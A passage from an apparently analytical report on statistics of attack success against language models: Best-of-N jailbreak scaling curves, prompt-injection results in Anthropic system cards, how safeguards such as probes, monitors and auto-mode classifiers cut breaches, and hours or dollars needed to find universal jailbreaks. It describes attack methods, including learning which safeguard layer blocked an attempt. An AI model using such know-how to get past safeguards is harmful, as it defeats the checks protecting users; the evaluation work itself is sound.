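For a prompt with p at 50%, the first measure is 99.9% after ten evaluations and the second is 0.1%. Across a set of prompts, as k increases, the first measure rises towards the share of prompts that can ever work, and the second falls towards the share that always work. The two measures describe opposite ends of the distribution of p, so calculating one from the other requires knowing the rest of the distribution.

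The researchers tested four attacks on five open models, using another model as the grader. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tried. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the grader, so it came from the grader's inconsistent verdicts and is not evidence about whether repeated attacks on a model are independent.

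For an attacker who needs only one success, the all-k measure understates the risk. It is more useful for checking grades. Suppose a grader wrongly flags a harmless reply 5% of the time, at random. Over 100 harmless replies, it will almost certainly flag at least one. If a tester grades each reply three times and counts it as a success only when all three verdicts flag it, the chance of a false success over the 100 replies drops to about 1%. Repeated grading doesn't help with a reply that the grader wrongly flags every time.

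### Why the exponent may drift

SABER's power law has a constant exponent, α. Biroli argues that the exponent rises with the number of attempts, N, using a model from the physics of glass. In the model, each request has a barrier that an attack must cross, and each variant adds a second barrier of random height. The chance of a harmful reply falls exponentially with the total height.

Averaging over variants gives each request an effective barrier, E, and a chance of success per new variant of exp(−E). In Biroli's data, E roughly follows a normal distribution across requests, so the chance of success follows a log-normal distribution. The share of requests that survive N variants, with one reply to each, is then:

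share surviving = average over requests of exp(−N × exp(−E))

The beta and log-normal distributions can both include many hard requests, but the log-normal includes fewer extremely hard ones because it thins out faster near a zero chance of success. Under a log-normal distribution, each tenfold increase in attempts therefore leaves a smaller fraction of the remaining requests unbroken than the previous increase did.

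For Qwen2.5-7B, graded by the HarmBench classifier, the measured exponent was 0.13 at 30 attempts, 0.24 at 100, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. With an exponent of 0.24, a tenfold increase in attempts leaves 58% of the surviving requests unbroken. With 0.65, it leaves 22%. Extrapolating from the slope at 100 attempts would therefore underestimate the attacker's later success. Most of SABER's errors were also underestimates.

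Biroli fitted both distributions to data from 100 variants per request and compared their forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 variants. With HarmBench grading, the log-normal forecasts of the surviving share were off by a typical factor of 1.04 for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.07 for Qwen2.5-7B, while the beta forecasts were off by factors of about 1.5 and 1.7. The log-normal model also did better on requests left out of the fit.

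This is good evidence against a constant exponent, but only for these two models, because Biroli did not run the 10,000-variant test on the other three. Adding noise inside a model also requires access to its internals, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. A smaller test used scrambled text instead, as the original Best-of-N study did, and supported the same general form. The log-normal fit used 300 replies to each of the 100 variants, 30,000 per request, so a tester with only 100 replies would probably get a less accurate forecast.

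The spread of barriers matters as well as their average height. The fitted values imply that about 20% of first attempts succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B and 5% against Qwen2.5-3B. But after 100 attempts, about 14% of requests would remain unbroken on Llama and only 3% on Qwen. Llama's barriers vary much more, so it has more easy requests and more very hard ones.

### A crossover to exponential growth

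Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a different departure from the power law. They sampled replies to harmful requests with and without added strings of text designed to weaken a model's safeguards. Without the strings, the surviving share followed a power law. With them, it could fall much faster, following:

share surviving k attempts ≈ C × k^(−ν) × exp(−m × k)

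The constant m depends on the safest requests. If some requests have a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero, m is zero and only the power law remains. If the attack has at least a 1% chance on every request, m is about 0.01, and the exponential term multiplies the surviving share by 0.37 after 100 attempts and by 0.00005 after 1,000. The curve for the small model Llama-3.2-3B showed this exponential decline under attack, while the curve for a stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law.

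Biroli replies that any finite set of requests will produce a similar bend. Once attackers have broken nearly every other request, the surviving share depends only on the hardest one, and its chance of surviving falls exponentially with further attempts. With 400 requests and a lenient grader, this happened for Qwen2.5-3B after about 110 attempts. When Biroli used random subsets, the bend came earlier for smaller ones, as this explanation implies.

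The reply shows that the bend alone does not prove that every request has a minimum chance of success, but it does not rule out a minimum for the attacks that Halder and colleagues used, which differed from Biroli's. Adding more requests would help to separate the explanations. If the bend keeps moving to higher numbers of attempts as requests are added, the size of the set is causing it, but if the bend stays where it is, there is probably a real minimum.

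Grading errors can create a false minimum. Biroli's lenient grader flagged about 1.4% of replies even on the 20 hardest requests, and in a blind check, humans confirmed only 2 of 97 such flags. With the stricter HarmBench grader, the bend for Qwen2.5-3B moved beyond 10,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues used a small model, Mistral-7B, as their grader, so errors could have contributed to their result. But with the same grader, the results followed a power law when no strings were added to the prompts, so errors would have to be more common in replies to the attacked prompts to have had this effect.

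### Three curves that agree up to 100 attempts

If ν and m are both zero in the formula from Halder and colleagues, the surviving share levels off at C. That is what happens if attacks can never succeed on some of the goals. The next table compares this possibility with the beta and log-normal distributions, using values chosen so that all three nearly agree up to 100 attempts:

- Beta: α is 0.16 and β is 17.
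- Log-normal: E has a mean of 6.74 and a standard deviation of 2.25. These are Biroli's values for Qwen2.5-7B when a reply counts as harmful only if both graders agree.
- Mixture: half of the goals never succeed, and the rest follow a beta distribution with α at 0.5 and β at 28.

| Attempts per goal | Beta | Log-normal | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
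| 100 | 26.8% | 26.8% | 26.7% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 61% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 88% | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 83% | 99.9% | 50% |

A test with 400 goals could not distinguish these curves at 100 attempts, because the standard error is about two percentage points and the curves differ by a tenth of a point. The number of successes on each goal would add some information, but mostly about the easier goals. Kazdan and colleagues point out that learning whether a goal has a 25% or a 75% chance of success per attempt reveals almost nothing about success over very many attempts, which depends on the chances near zero.

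They also describe how a fit to few attempts can give the wrong exponent. Suppose the surviving share is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small term that shrinks slowly. The large term dominates the early data but the small one determines the later share, so extending the early slope would overestimate the attacker's eventual success. This is the opposite of the error in Biroli's data. The mixture is the extreme case, because its second term does not shrink at all.

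### "Never" and "very rarely"

Biroli's data show why zero successes are hard to interpret. Under the strictest grading, 43 of the 400 requests to Qwen2.5-7B never succeeded in 10,000 attempts. The log-normal curve in the table predicts about 47 such requests, even though it assumes that every request has some chance of success. So all 43 could be possible but very hard, or some could be impossible.

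If n independent attempts on a goal all fail, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success per attempt is about 3/n. After 10,000 failures, the limit is 0.03%, which would allow about 300 successes in a million attempts. If the chance is one in 100,000, there is a 90% probability that 10,000 attempts will all fail, but at least one success is almost certain in a million. To show with 95% confidence that a goal's chance of success is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million attempts on it, all of them failures.

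Some published intervals leave out this uncertainty. In a second experiment, Aljumaily and colleagues combined two defences against prompt injection on Qwen2.5-7B and saw no successes in 156 attacks. They repeatedly resampled these results to estimate the chance of success within ten attempts, and got 0% with an interval of 0% to 0%, because resampling a set of failures can only produce failures. But 156 failures are also compatible with a success rate of 1.9% per attempt, or about 17% over ten attempts if every task is equally hard.

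The usual forecasting methods do not settle the question either. Both *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* and Kazdan and colleagues assume that every goal's chance of success lies strictly between zero and one, so their models approach 100% success with enough attempts, whatever the data. Biroli's model does too, and it treats a request that never succeeded as one whose barrier was too high to measure.

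Forecasts are also harder to tell apart when safeguards work well, because even a poor curve can't be off by much when few requests have been broken. Biroli tested 200 HarmBench requests on Qwen2.5-3B. Under the strictest grading, 135 of them survived all 1,950 attempts. Biroli's forecast of the surviving share was off by about 1%, and no other method was off by more than about 10%. With the lenient grader, which counted far more replies as harmful, a simple power law was off by a factor of six.

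Biroli also checked 96 replies that both graders had passed as harmless and found that 3 were harmful. The sample is small, but the graders passed 3.8 million replies, so some requests recorded as unbroken may already have drawn a harmful reply.

Stronger evidence that an attack will never succeed has to come from how a system works. Aljumaily and colleagues also tested a monitor, ordinary software that checks each action an AI agent proposes against a list of what the user's task permits. If the list excludes an action, the monitor blocks it however often the agent tries. On Qwen2.5-7B, 12 of 156 attacks got past the monitor, all on the same one of the 13 tasks. In that task, the attacker wanted the agent to write a false report, and the agent was allowed to write reports. The estimated attack success rate was 8% whether the attacker had one, three or ten attempts. This is close to all-or-nothing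 protection, though it depends on correct code and a complete list. A more carelessly written monitor would have let through 18 of 33 attack variants.

### What the tail means for a whole deployment

A developer might use any of the three curves to estimate how many attacks will succeed on a service that receives a million attempts. How much the choice of curve matters depends on how attackers spread those attempts over goals. The table gives the expected number of goals achieved if attempts are independent and the goals resemble those in the test.

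| How attackers spread a million attempts | Beta | Log-normal | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 goals, one attempt each | 9,300 | 12,800 | 8,800 |
| 10,000 goals, 100 attempts each | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| 100 goals, 10,000 attempts each | 64 | 88 | 47 |
| One goal, 1,000,000 attempts | 0.83 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The first two rows are within the range that a test with 100 attempts per goal can measure. The gap in the first row comes from a few very easy goals in the log-normal distribution, and testers could narrow it by testing more goals. In the last two rows, the answer depends on the shape of the tail, which the test did not measure. A single forecast for these cases assumes one shape, so a developer would do better to report the range.

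The count also depends on whether the developer pools different people's attempts. If 10,000 people each try the same prohibited request 100 times, the pooled total is a million attempts. That total is the relevant number when the first person to succeed can publish the answer for everyone, and the three curves give different estimates for it. If each person has to succeed separately to do harm, the relevant number is 100, where the curves agree.

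## Prompt-injection results in Anthropic's system cards, by number of attempts

To fit curves like these, a tester needs the number of successes on each goal, which AI companies seldom publish. Anthropic publishes less detailed figures in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models. Cards from November 2025 to September 2026 gave success rates for prompt injection after one attempt and after 10, 15, 100 or 200. VentureBeat, reporting on the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, described Anthropic as the only developer publishing such numbers. These rates are enough to check whether a single block rate could explain how the risk grew with repeated attempts.

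The series discussed here ends with the September card, which covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Their successors came out on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card for those models also has a section on prompt injection, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### What counts as an attempt

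Each test consists of scenarios that pair an ordinary task for an AI agent with a harmful action the attacker wants, such as sending private data to a stranger. Each scenario therefore corresponds to a goal. The number of attempts, k, means something different in each test.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming (ART) | 1, 10 and 100 | A fixed collection by expert testers |
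| Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) | 1, 10 and 15 | A newer fixed collection by contest participants |
| Coding and graphical interface | 200 | An automated attacker, trained on the same scenarios |
| Web browser | 100, later 10 | An adaptive attacker, later a fixed set of attacks |

In the first two tests, the attacker does not adapt to the model. The security company Gray Swan holds public contests in which people attack AI agents, and it selected attacks that had worked against several models. The Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cards used the ART benchmark. By July 2026 Claude models scored close to the maximum on it, so Anthropic switched to IPI, which then had 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Anthropic describes the result as the probability that an attacker "finds a successful attack" within k attempts, which suggests that each attempt uses a different attack.

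The automated attacker is a Gray Swan program named Shade. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic described an attacker with 200 attempts to refine its attack. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing one that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models and then ran unchanged against the new ones. Such an attacker is well adapted to the scenarios but not to the model under test. The browser test changed similarly. Its September attacks came from testing against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on later models.

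Anthropic reports most results for coding, graphical interfaces and browsers both with and without extra safeguards. The safeguards include probes, which check what the agent reads for hidden instructions. Some products also have auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic's models ran on IPI without any safeguards specific to prompt injection.

These counts don't measure what happens when one malicious email reaches many people. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If attacks like it succeed 0.1% of the time, the attacker will succeed once on average. But most such emails might fool no agents, while a few fool nearly every agent that reads them. The success rate for 15 different attacks on one scenario therefore doesn't measure how often one attack would work on 15 people's agents.

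### Growth compared with a uniform rate

The uniform forecast in the next table is the simple conversion, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate for one attempt and k is the number of attempts. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest come from the system cards. GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model that Gray Swan tested alongside Anthropic's. GUI stands for graphical user interface, where the agent operates a computer through its screen.

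| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts, k | Uniform forecast | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, GUI | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, GUI with safeguards | 9.7% | 200 | 100% | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, IPI (July) | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI (July) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
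| Opus 5, IPI (September) | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1, IPI (September) | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Every reported figure is below the forecast. The gap is widest where attackers had many attempts and a fairly high chance of success on each. For Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, if every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, the success rate would reach 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The attacker had 200 attempts and succeeded in 11 of the 14 scenarios, which is also 78.6%.

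The gaps for the strongest models are less informative because Anthropic rounds its figures. A published 0.1% could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, so the uniform forecast for 15 attempts could be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. Fable 5.1's reported 1.0% is within that range, so it isn't evidence against a uniform rate. For Opus 5 in July, the same rounding gives a forecast of 2.2% to 3.7%, just above the reported 2.0%. But 0.2% of 1,130 attacks is only two or three successes, so chance could easily explain the rest of the gap, even if Gray Swan ran each attack several times.

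At such low rates, a test with few attempts can hardly detect differences between scenarios, because the chance of at least one success in k attempts is close to k times the average rate, however the successes are distributed among scenarios. Vaccine trials with few infections have the same limitation.

### What extra safeguards add

The paired results can be compared as in a vaccine trial, with the same model, unprotected, serving as the control group. The next table gives three pairs from the Shade tests. Anthropic published the first pair in February 2026 and the other two in July. In all three, the model used extended thinking, which means it reasoned at length before acting.

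| Model and test | Successful attempts | Reduction | Scenarios breached | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, GUI | 17.8% → 9.7% | 46% | 11 → 8 of 14 | 27% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% → 2.09% | 70% | 23 → 15 of 40 | 35% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% → 0.18% | 68% | 13 → 4 of 40 | 69% |

The probes stopped a similar share of otherwise successful attempts against both models, about 70% for Opus 4.8 and two-thirds for Opus 5. But they prevented any breach in only about a third of the scenarios that were breached without them for Opus 4.8, compared with two-thirds for Opus 5. This is because Opus 4.8 failed more often in each breached scenario. Without the probes, Shade succeeded about 560 times against Opus 4.8, or some 24 times per breached scenario, so several successes remained in many of those scenarios after the probes were added. Against Opus 5 it succeeded about 45 times, or three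 or four times per breached scenario, and the probes often stopped them all.

A leaky vaccine's cumulative efficacy falls below its per-exposure efficacy in the same way. A developer that adds the same probes to a weak model and a strong one could therefore report very different benefits depending on whether it counts attempts or scenarios.

The pattern does not appear in every pair. For Mythos 5, the probes reduced successful attempts only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11. By chance, two runs of the same test can differ by a few breached scenarios, so the reductions in the table are also imprecise.

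### Explanations for the shortfall

If attempts are independent, growth slower than the uniform forecast means that some scenarios are harder than others, as in the SABER study. The clearest case is Opus 5 in a graphical interface. Its published rate of 0.54% equals 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic reports that all 15 came from a single scenario out of 14. At a uniform rate, they would have been spread over about nine scenarios.

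If attacks never succeeded in 37% of scenarios and each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in the rest, the success rates would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100, almost exactly as reported for Opus 4.5. This match does not prove that any scenario is immune to attack. If each attempt in the resistant group had a 0.05% chance of success, the rate for 100 attempts would rise only to about 65%, but the forecast for 1,000 attempts would rise from 63% to 78%.

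Dependence between attempts could also produce a shortfall. If many of the attacks are variations on one idea, a scenario that resists the first is likely to resist the others. One way to express this is to ask how many independent attempts at the one-attempt rate would give the reported result:

effective attempts = ln(1 − reported success within k attempts) / ln(1 − success in one attempt)

For Opus 4.5, ten attempts had the effect of about 8.5 independent ones, and 100 had the effect of about 21. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 had the effect of about seven. Gray Swan removed duplicate attacks before it built IPI, which should reduce overlap between attacks, though similar ones may remain. The published totals don't show how much of the shortfall comes from overlapping attacks and how much from scenarios that are hard to attack. An attacker who invented a new kind of attack would avoid the overlap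 but would still face the hard scenarios.

Shade's results are also harder to interpret because an attacker that finds a method that works may keep using it. Repeated successes in one scenario would raise the success rate per attempt without increasing the number of scenarios breached. The 15 successes against Opus 5 could all have come from repeating the same method.

Improvement over time cannot explain the shortfall by itself. The 17.8% for Opus 4.6 is presumably an average over all the attempts, which is how later cards report it. It cannot come from a single try at each of the 14 scenarios, because that would give a multiple of 7.1%. If all scenarios were equally hard and Shade's chance of success rose steadily during the test, the chance of at least one success would be slightly higher than with a constant rate that had the same average. So if Shade did improve, the scenarios must differ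 in difficulty, or the attempts must overlap, by even more than the shortfall suggests.

The two published rates may also be different kinds of average. In September, Anthropic reported a one-attempt success rate of 0.6% for Fable 5 on IPI. It also reported success rates across individual runs, which were 1.13% when an older model answered in its place and 1.43% when Fable 5 answered directly. Both are about twice the one-attempt figure, possibly because the one-attempt figure weights every scenario equally, while the run figures give more weight to scenarios with more attacks. Using the higher rates in the formula would give a forecast of about 17% for 15 attempts instead of 9%, and the reported 6.5% would then seem to show far more heterogeneity than it does.

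### When every attack fails

Some of the cards report no successes at all. In the July browser test, Anthropic gave attackers ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. The 95% upper bound after n independent failures, earlier approximated as 3/n, is exactly the value of p for which:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

With 129 scenarios, p is 2.3%. An attacker with ten attempts could therefore succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, and a test of this size would still have had at least a 5% chance of finding no successful attacks. Counting the 1,290 attempts separately gives a bound of 0.23% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 21% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the ten attempts at each scenario are independent. If they tend to succeed or fail together, the test is equivalent to little more than 129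 independent trials and can't support a reliable forecast beyond ten attempts.

The result also needs to be compared with the result without safeguards. With its safeguards off, Opus 5 was breached in only 11 of the 129 scenarios, so auto mode had nothing to stop in the other 118. No breaches in 11 scenarios would leave an upper bound of 24% on the share of breaches that auto mode fails to stop. The results for Opus 4.8 are better evidence that the safeguards themselves work, because in the same test it was breached in 81 scenarios without safeguards and in one with auto mode.

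A longer run of failed attacks gives a tighter upper bound on the success rate. Suppose members of the public send 6,000 attacks to one AI assistant and all of them fail. If the attacks are alike and independent, the upper bound is about 0.05% per attempt. Even at that rate, an attacker who made 2,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the 6,000 attacks were 200 different ideas, each sent 30 times with the same result, the bound would be 1.5%.

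Both bounds also assume that future attackers resemble those in the test. They can be far too low if attackers improve, as happened with Opus 4.5. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Shade had never succeeded against the model in a graphical interface when the model used extended thinking. With 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, the upper bounds would have been about 0.1% of attempts and 19% of scenarios. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan on a stronger version of Shade. In February 2026 it reported that this version succeeded on 28.0% of single attempts against the same model, and in 11 of the 14 scenarios within 200 attempts.

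This can happen without any statistical mistake, because a 95% bound accounts for chance variation in a sample of one kind of attack, and the stronger attacker produced another kind. Another 10,000 failed attempts by the first version of Shade would have tightened the bound without making it more relevant to the second version. Anthropic had warned in the November card that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better.

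The coding test produced a similar surprise in September 2026. With the old version of Shade, 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 27 of 40 scenarios. A new version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded on 90.93% of attempts and in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker far better placed than a real one, who would not know the scenarios in advance and would risk detection with each attempt. Even so, the old success rate depended heavily on how good the attacker was.

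Filtering can also make a success rate of zero misleading. When a separate classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cybersecurity risk, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the new attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly, and none of those attacks succeeded. Across all requests, 56.87% succeeded, all through the older model. The classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking from the ones Fable 5.1 answered, so the zero is weak evidence of how Fable 5.1 would do without the classifier. Users of the product face the whole system anyway.

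### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that the tester has to define by specifying the system under attack, the set of goals, what the attacker can do, what counts as success and how to combine repeated attempts. They argue that two rates are comparable only if both estimate the same quantity and each is a valid measurement of it.

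The first condition rules out comparing the success rate for one attempt with the rate for 100, unless the aim is only to show which model is safer. Anthropic makes such a comparison when it points out that a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%). More attempts can only help the attacker, so the difference in attempts favours GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Opus 5 still has the lower rate. But the two rates are not a valid basis for calculating how much safer Opus 5 is.

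The second condition can fail even when both tests have the same design. Suppose attackers breach each of two systems in 20% of runs, but the grader detects 95% of the breaches in one and 70% in the other. The published rates would be 19% and 14%. More attempts or more scenarios would make both rates more precise but would not remove the false difference.

### Comparisons across cards

The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 for 100 attempts on ART is 63% in The Decoder and 16.5% in the February 2026 card, although the model had not changed. The 63% figure probably comes from the broader of two charts in the November card, which included jailbreaks and direct attacks by the user as well as indirect attacks. In February Anthropic reported only indirect attacks, and it had also corrected grading errors. So the two figures fail the first condition, and the earlier one may also fail the second.

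The numbers can also lose their context when others repeat them. VentureBeat attributed the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% to Shade's attacks in coding environments. But in Anthropic's coding table, with extended thinking on, Shade succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 0.3% of single attempts and in 10% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded more often in September's tests than in July's. The success rate for 15 attempts on IPI rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, and the original Shade attacker's success rate in coding rose from 0.56% to 2.68%. The likeliest reasons are changes to the tests. The IPI benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, and the coding tests included the fallback to Opus 4.8 for the first time. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the coding requests to Opus 5 that received a valid response. The fallback is a safeguard against misuse for hacking, but it apparently made prompt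 injection more likely to succeed.

Other rows contained a settings error. Gray Swan found that its earlier runs "without thinking" for the newest models had left thinking on. In the graphical interface, the published success rate for Opus 5 without thinking rose from 0.39% in July to 3.57% after the correction. The tests also included the fallback by then, so the error may not account for all of the increase.

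Comparing two models within one card avoids many of these problems. Across cards, Opus 4.6 looks much worse than Opus 4.5 in a graphical interface, with an attack success rate of 17.8% per attempt compared with zero. The February card reports results for both models against the stronger attacker, which succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts against Opus 4.6 and 28.0% against Opus 4.5. Within 200 attempts, the attacker breached 11 of the 14 scenarios for each model. Whether Opus 4.6 is an improvement therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make.

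### Comparisons across companies and interfaces

Anthropic's comparison with other companies' models is more useful because an outside firm, Gray Swan, tested them all with the same attacks. In July, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, the strongest rival, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Gray Swan tested the rivals through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards, while the Claude models had none. Extra safeguards would normally help the rivals, so they are unlikely to explain Opus 5's lead.

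The choice of attacks could bias the comparison in either direction. Gray Swan collected the attacks in contests against particular models, and those models tend to do worse on the benchmark because people had tailored attacks to them. In July Anthropic therefore warned that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been in the contest, was not directly comparable. In September it left such models out. A new model might still share the weaknesses of a closely related model that was in the contest, and leaving out the related model would not correct for that.

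The size of the lead also varies with k. The attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was about 16 times the rate against Opus 5 for one attempt and ten times for 15. The ratio will probably keep shrinking as attempts increase, because a rate that is already high has less room to grow. A statement that one model is ten times as secure as another is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts.

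Comparisons between interfaces are the least reliable. VentureBeat reported that the "same attack" on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in coding but had a 78.6% success rate in a graphical interface. The two tests used different scenarios, and the attacker in the graphical interface was the new, stronger version of Shade. Anthropic reported that the original version also had a success rate of zero in the graphical interface when extended thinking was on.

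By September the order had reversed. The stronger coding attacker succeeded on 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, and the attacker in the graphical interface succeeded on 0.18%. Each time, the interface that looked less secure was the one for which Gray Swan had most recently built a better attacker. Testers would have to put equal effort into attacking both interfaces to find out which is weaker, and the number of attempts does not measure effort.

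## Hours and dollars to a universal jailbreak

Forecasts based on attempt counts depend on later attempts resembling earlier ones. But a skilled attacker changes the attack after each failure and, once a method works, can reuse it for other goals. The chance of success may then jump from almost zero to almost one within a few attempts, which a curve fitted to the earlier failures would not predict. Some testers therefore measure the hours, money or computing power needed to find a reusable method.

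### Attackers who learn

Suppose a system has three layers of safeguards, and each new idea has a 1 in 300 chance of getting past any one layer. An attacker who starts over every time has to beat all three at once, which takes 27 million attempts on average. If the attacker can tell which layer stopped each attempt, they can work on one layer at a time and keep whatever works. Each layer then takes 300 attempts on average, so all three take about 900.

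The table shows the chance that this second attacker has beaten all three layers. The last column is a forecast that matches that chance at 100 attempts and then assumes a uniform rate.

| Attempts | Attacker who learns | Uniform forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 8% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 4.6% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 9% |

Uniform forecasts were too high in the Best-of-N and prompt-injection tests, but this one is far too low because the attacker is making progress that the success rate does not reflect.

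A long run of failures also predicts the next ten attempts poorly. After 1,000 failures, every attacker has a success rate of zero, but an attacker who has beaten two of the three layers has a 3.3% chance of beating the third within ten more attempts. An attacker who has beaten none has less than a one in 100,000 chance of beating all three in those ten attempts. If an attacker beats the last layer on the 1,000th attempt and the finished method works 90% of the time, the success rate so far is 0.1%, but about nine of the next ten attempts will succeed.

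When an attacker learns from failures, each one may raise the chance that the next attempt succeeds. SABER's forecasts would then move in the wrong direction, because each failure lowers its estimate for the next attempt on the same goal. Real systems may not reveal which layer blocked a message, which would slow this kind of learning.

A jailbreak is universal if it works on most prohibited requests in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why such jailbreaks are especially dangerous. A novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and could not check whether they were right, so an occasional success would be of limited use. Discovering a single universal jailbreak also makes nearly all of an attacker's goals easy at once.

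### Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a defence that uses separate models, called classifiers, to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. To win, participants had to get answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

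Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the best result was six out of ten. One report at first appeared to succeed fully, but it relied on a software error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it.

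This prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers.

If people found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, 4,720 hours without one would imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least 1,600 hours on average. But a constant rate assumes that people don't learn as they search. The 405 people invited averaged less than 12 hours each. If one person needs 40 hours of learning to find a jailbreak, hundreds of people could each spend 12 hours and never find it.

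### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a team that tests AI systems by attacking them. The team's leader, Xander Davies, said in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that it had broken every model it had tried (Davies, 2025). Its work included finding attacks on Anthropic's classifiers and helping to fix them.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, compares how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two leading systems released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first took ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

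AISI gives only one time for each system, and luck affects how long a search takes. If search times varied like the waits between random events, these two results would be compatible with a true ratio from just over 1 to about 1,600. The need for a new method is therefore better evidence of progress than the figure of 40.

The time also varies greatly by model and type of request. Davies reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. He called time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team's attacks had become more sophisticated as defences improved.

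More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. In data from a public contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a standard capability test explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R-squared = 0.097). Davies attributes the main improvements to companies' investment in safeguards.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger relationship. Language models did the attacking, in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker, and the target's capability explained most of the variation in its vulnerability (R-squared = 0.83). This calculation left out four early Llama models that were unusually robust for their capability. Their robustness fits Davies's view that safety work matters.

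The two results may differ because the attackers differed. Panfilov and colleagues' strongest attacker was less capable than many of its targets, so a more capable target could outmatch it. AISI's data came from attacks people had developed in a contest, and a good human attacker may be able to beat weak and strong models alike.

Later results do not show a steady rise in the time required. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that AISI had taken six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours, probably for the same test.

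The drop from seven hours to six could reflect better attackers, weaker safeguards or both. AISI had gained experience between the two tests, and in February 2026 it had introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The tests also covered different subjects, biology in the earlier one and hacking in the later one.

### The price of a search

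FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak in dollars. Its team built candidate jailbreaks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team assembled 1,000 candidates at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500.

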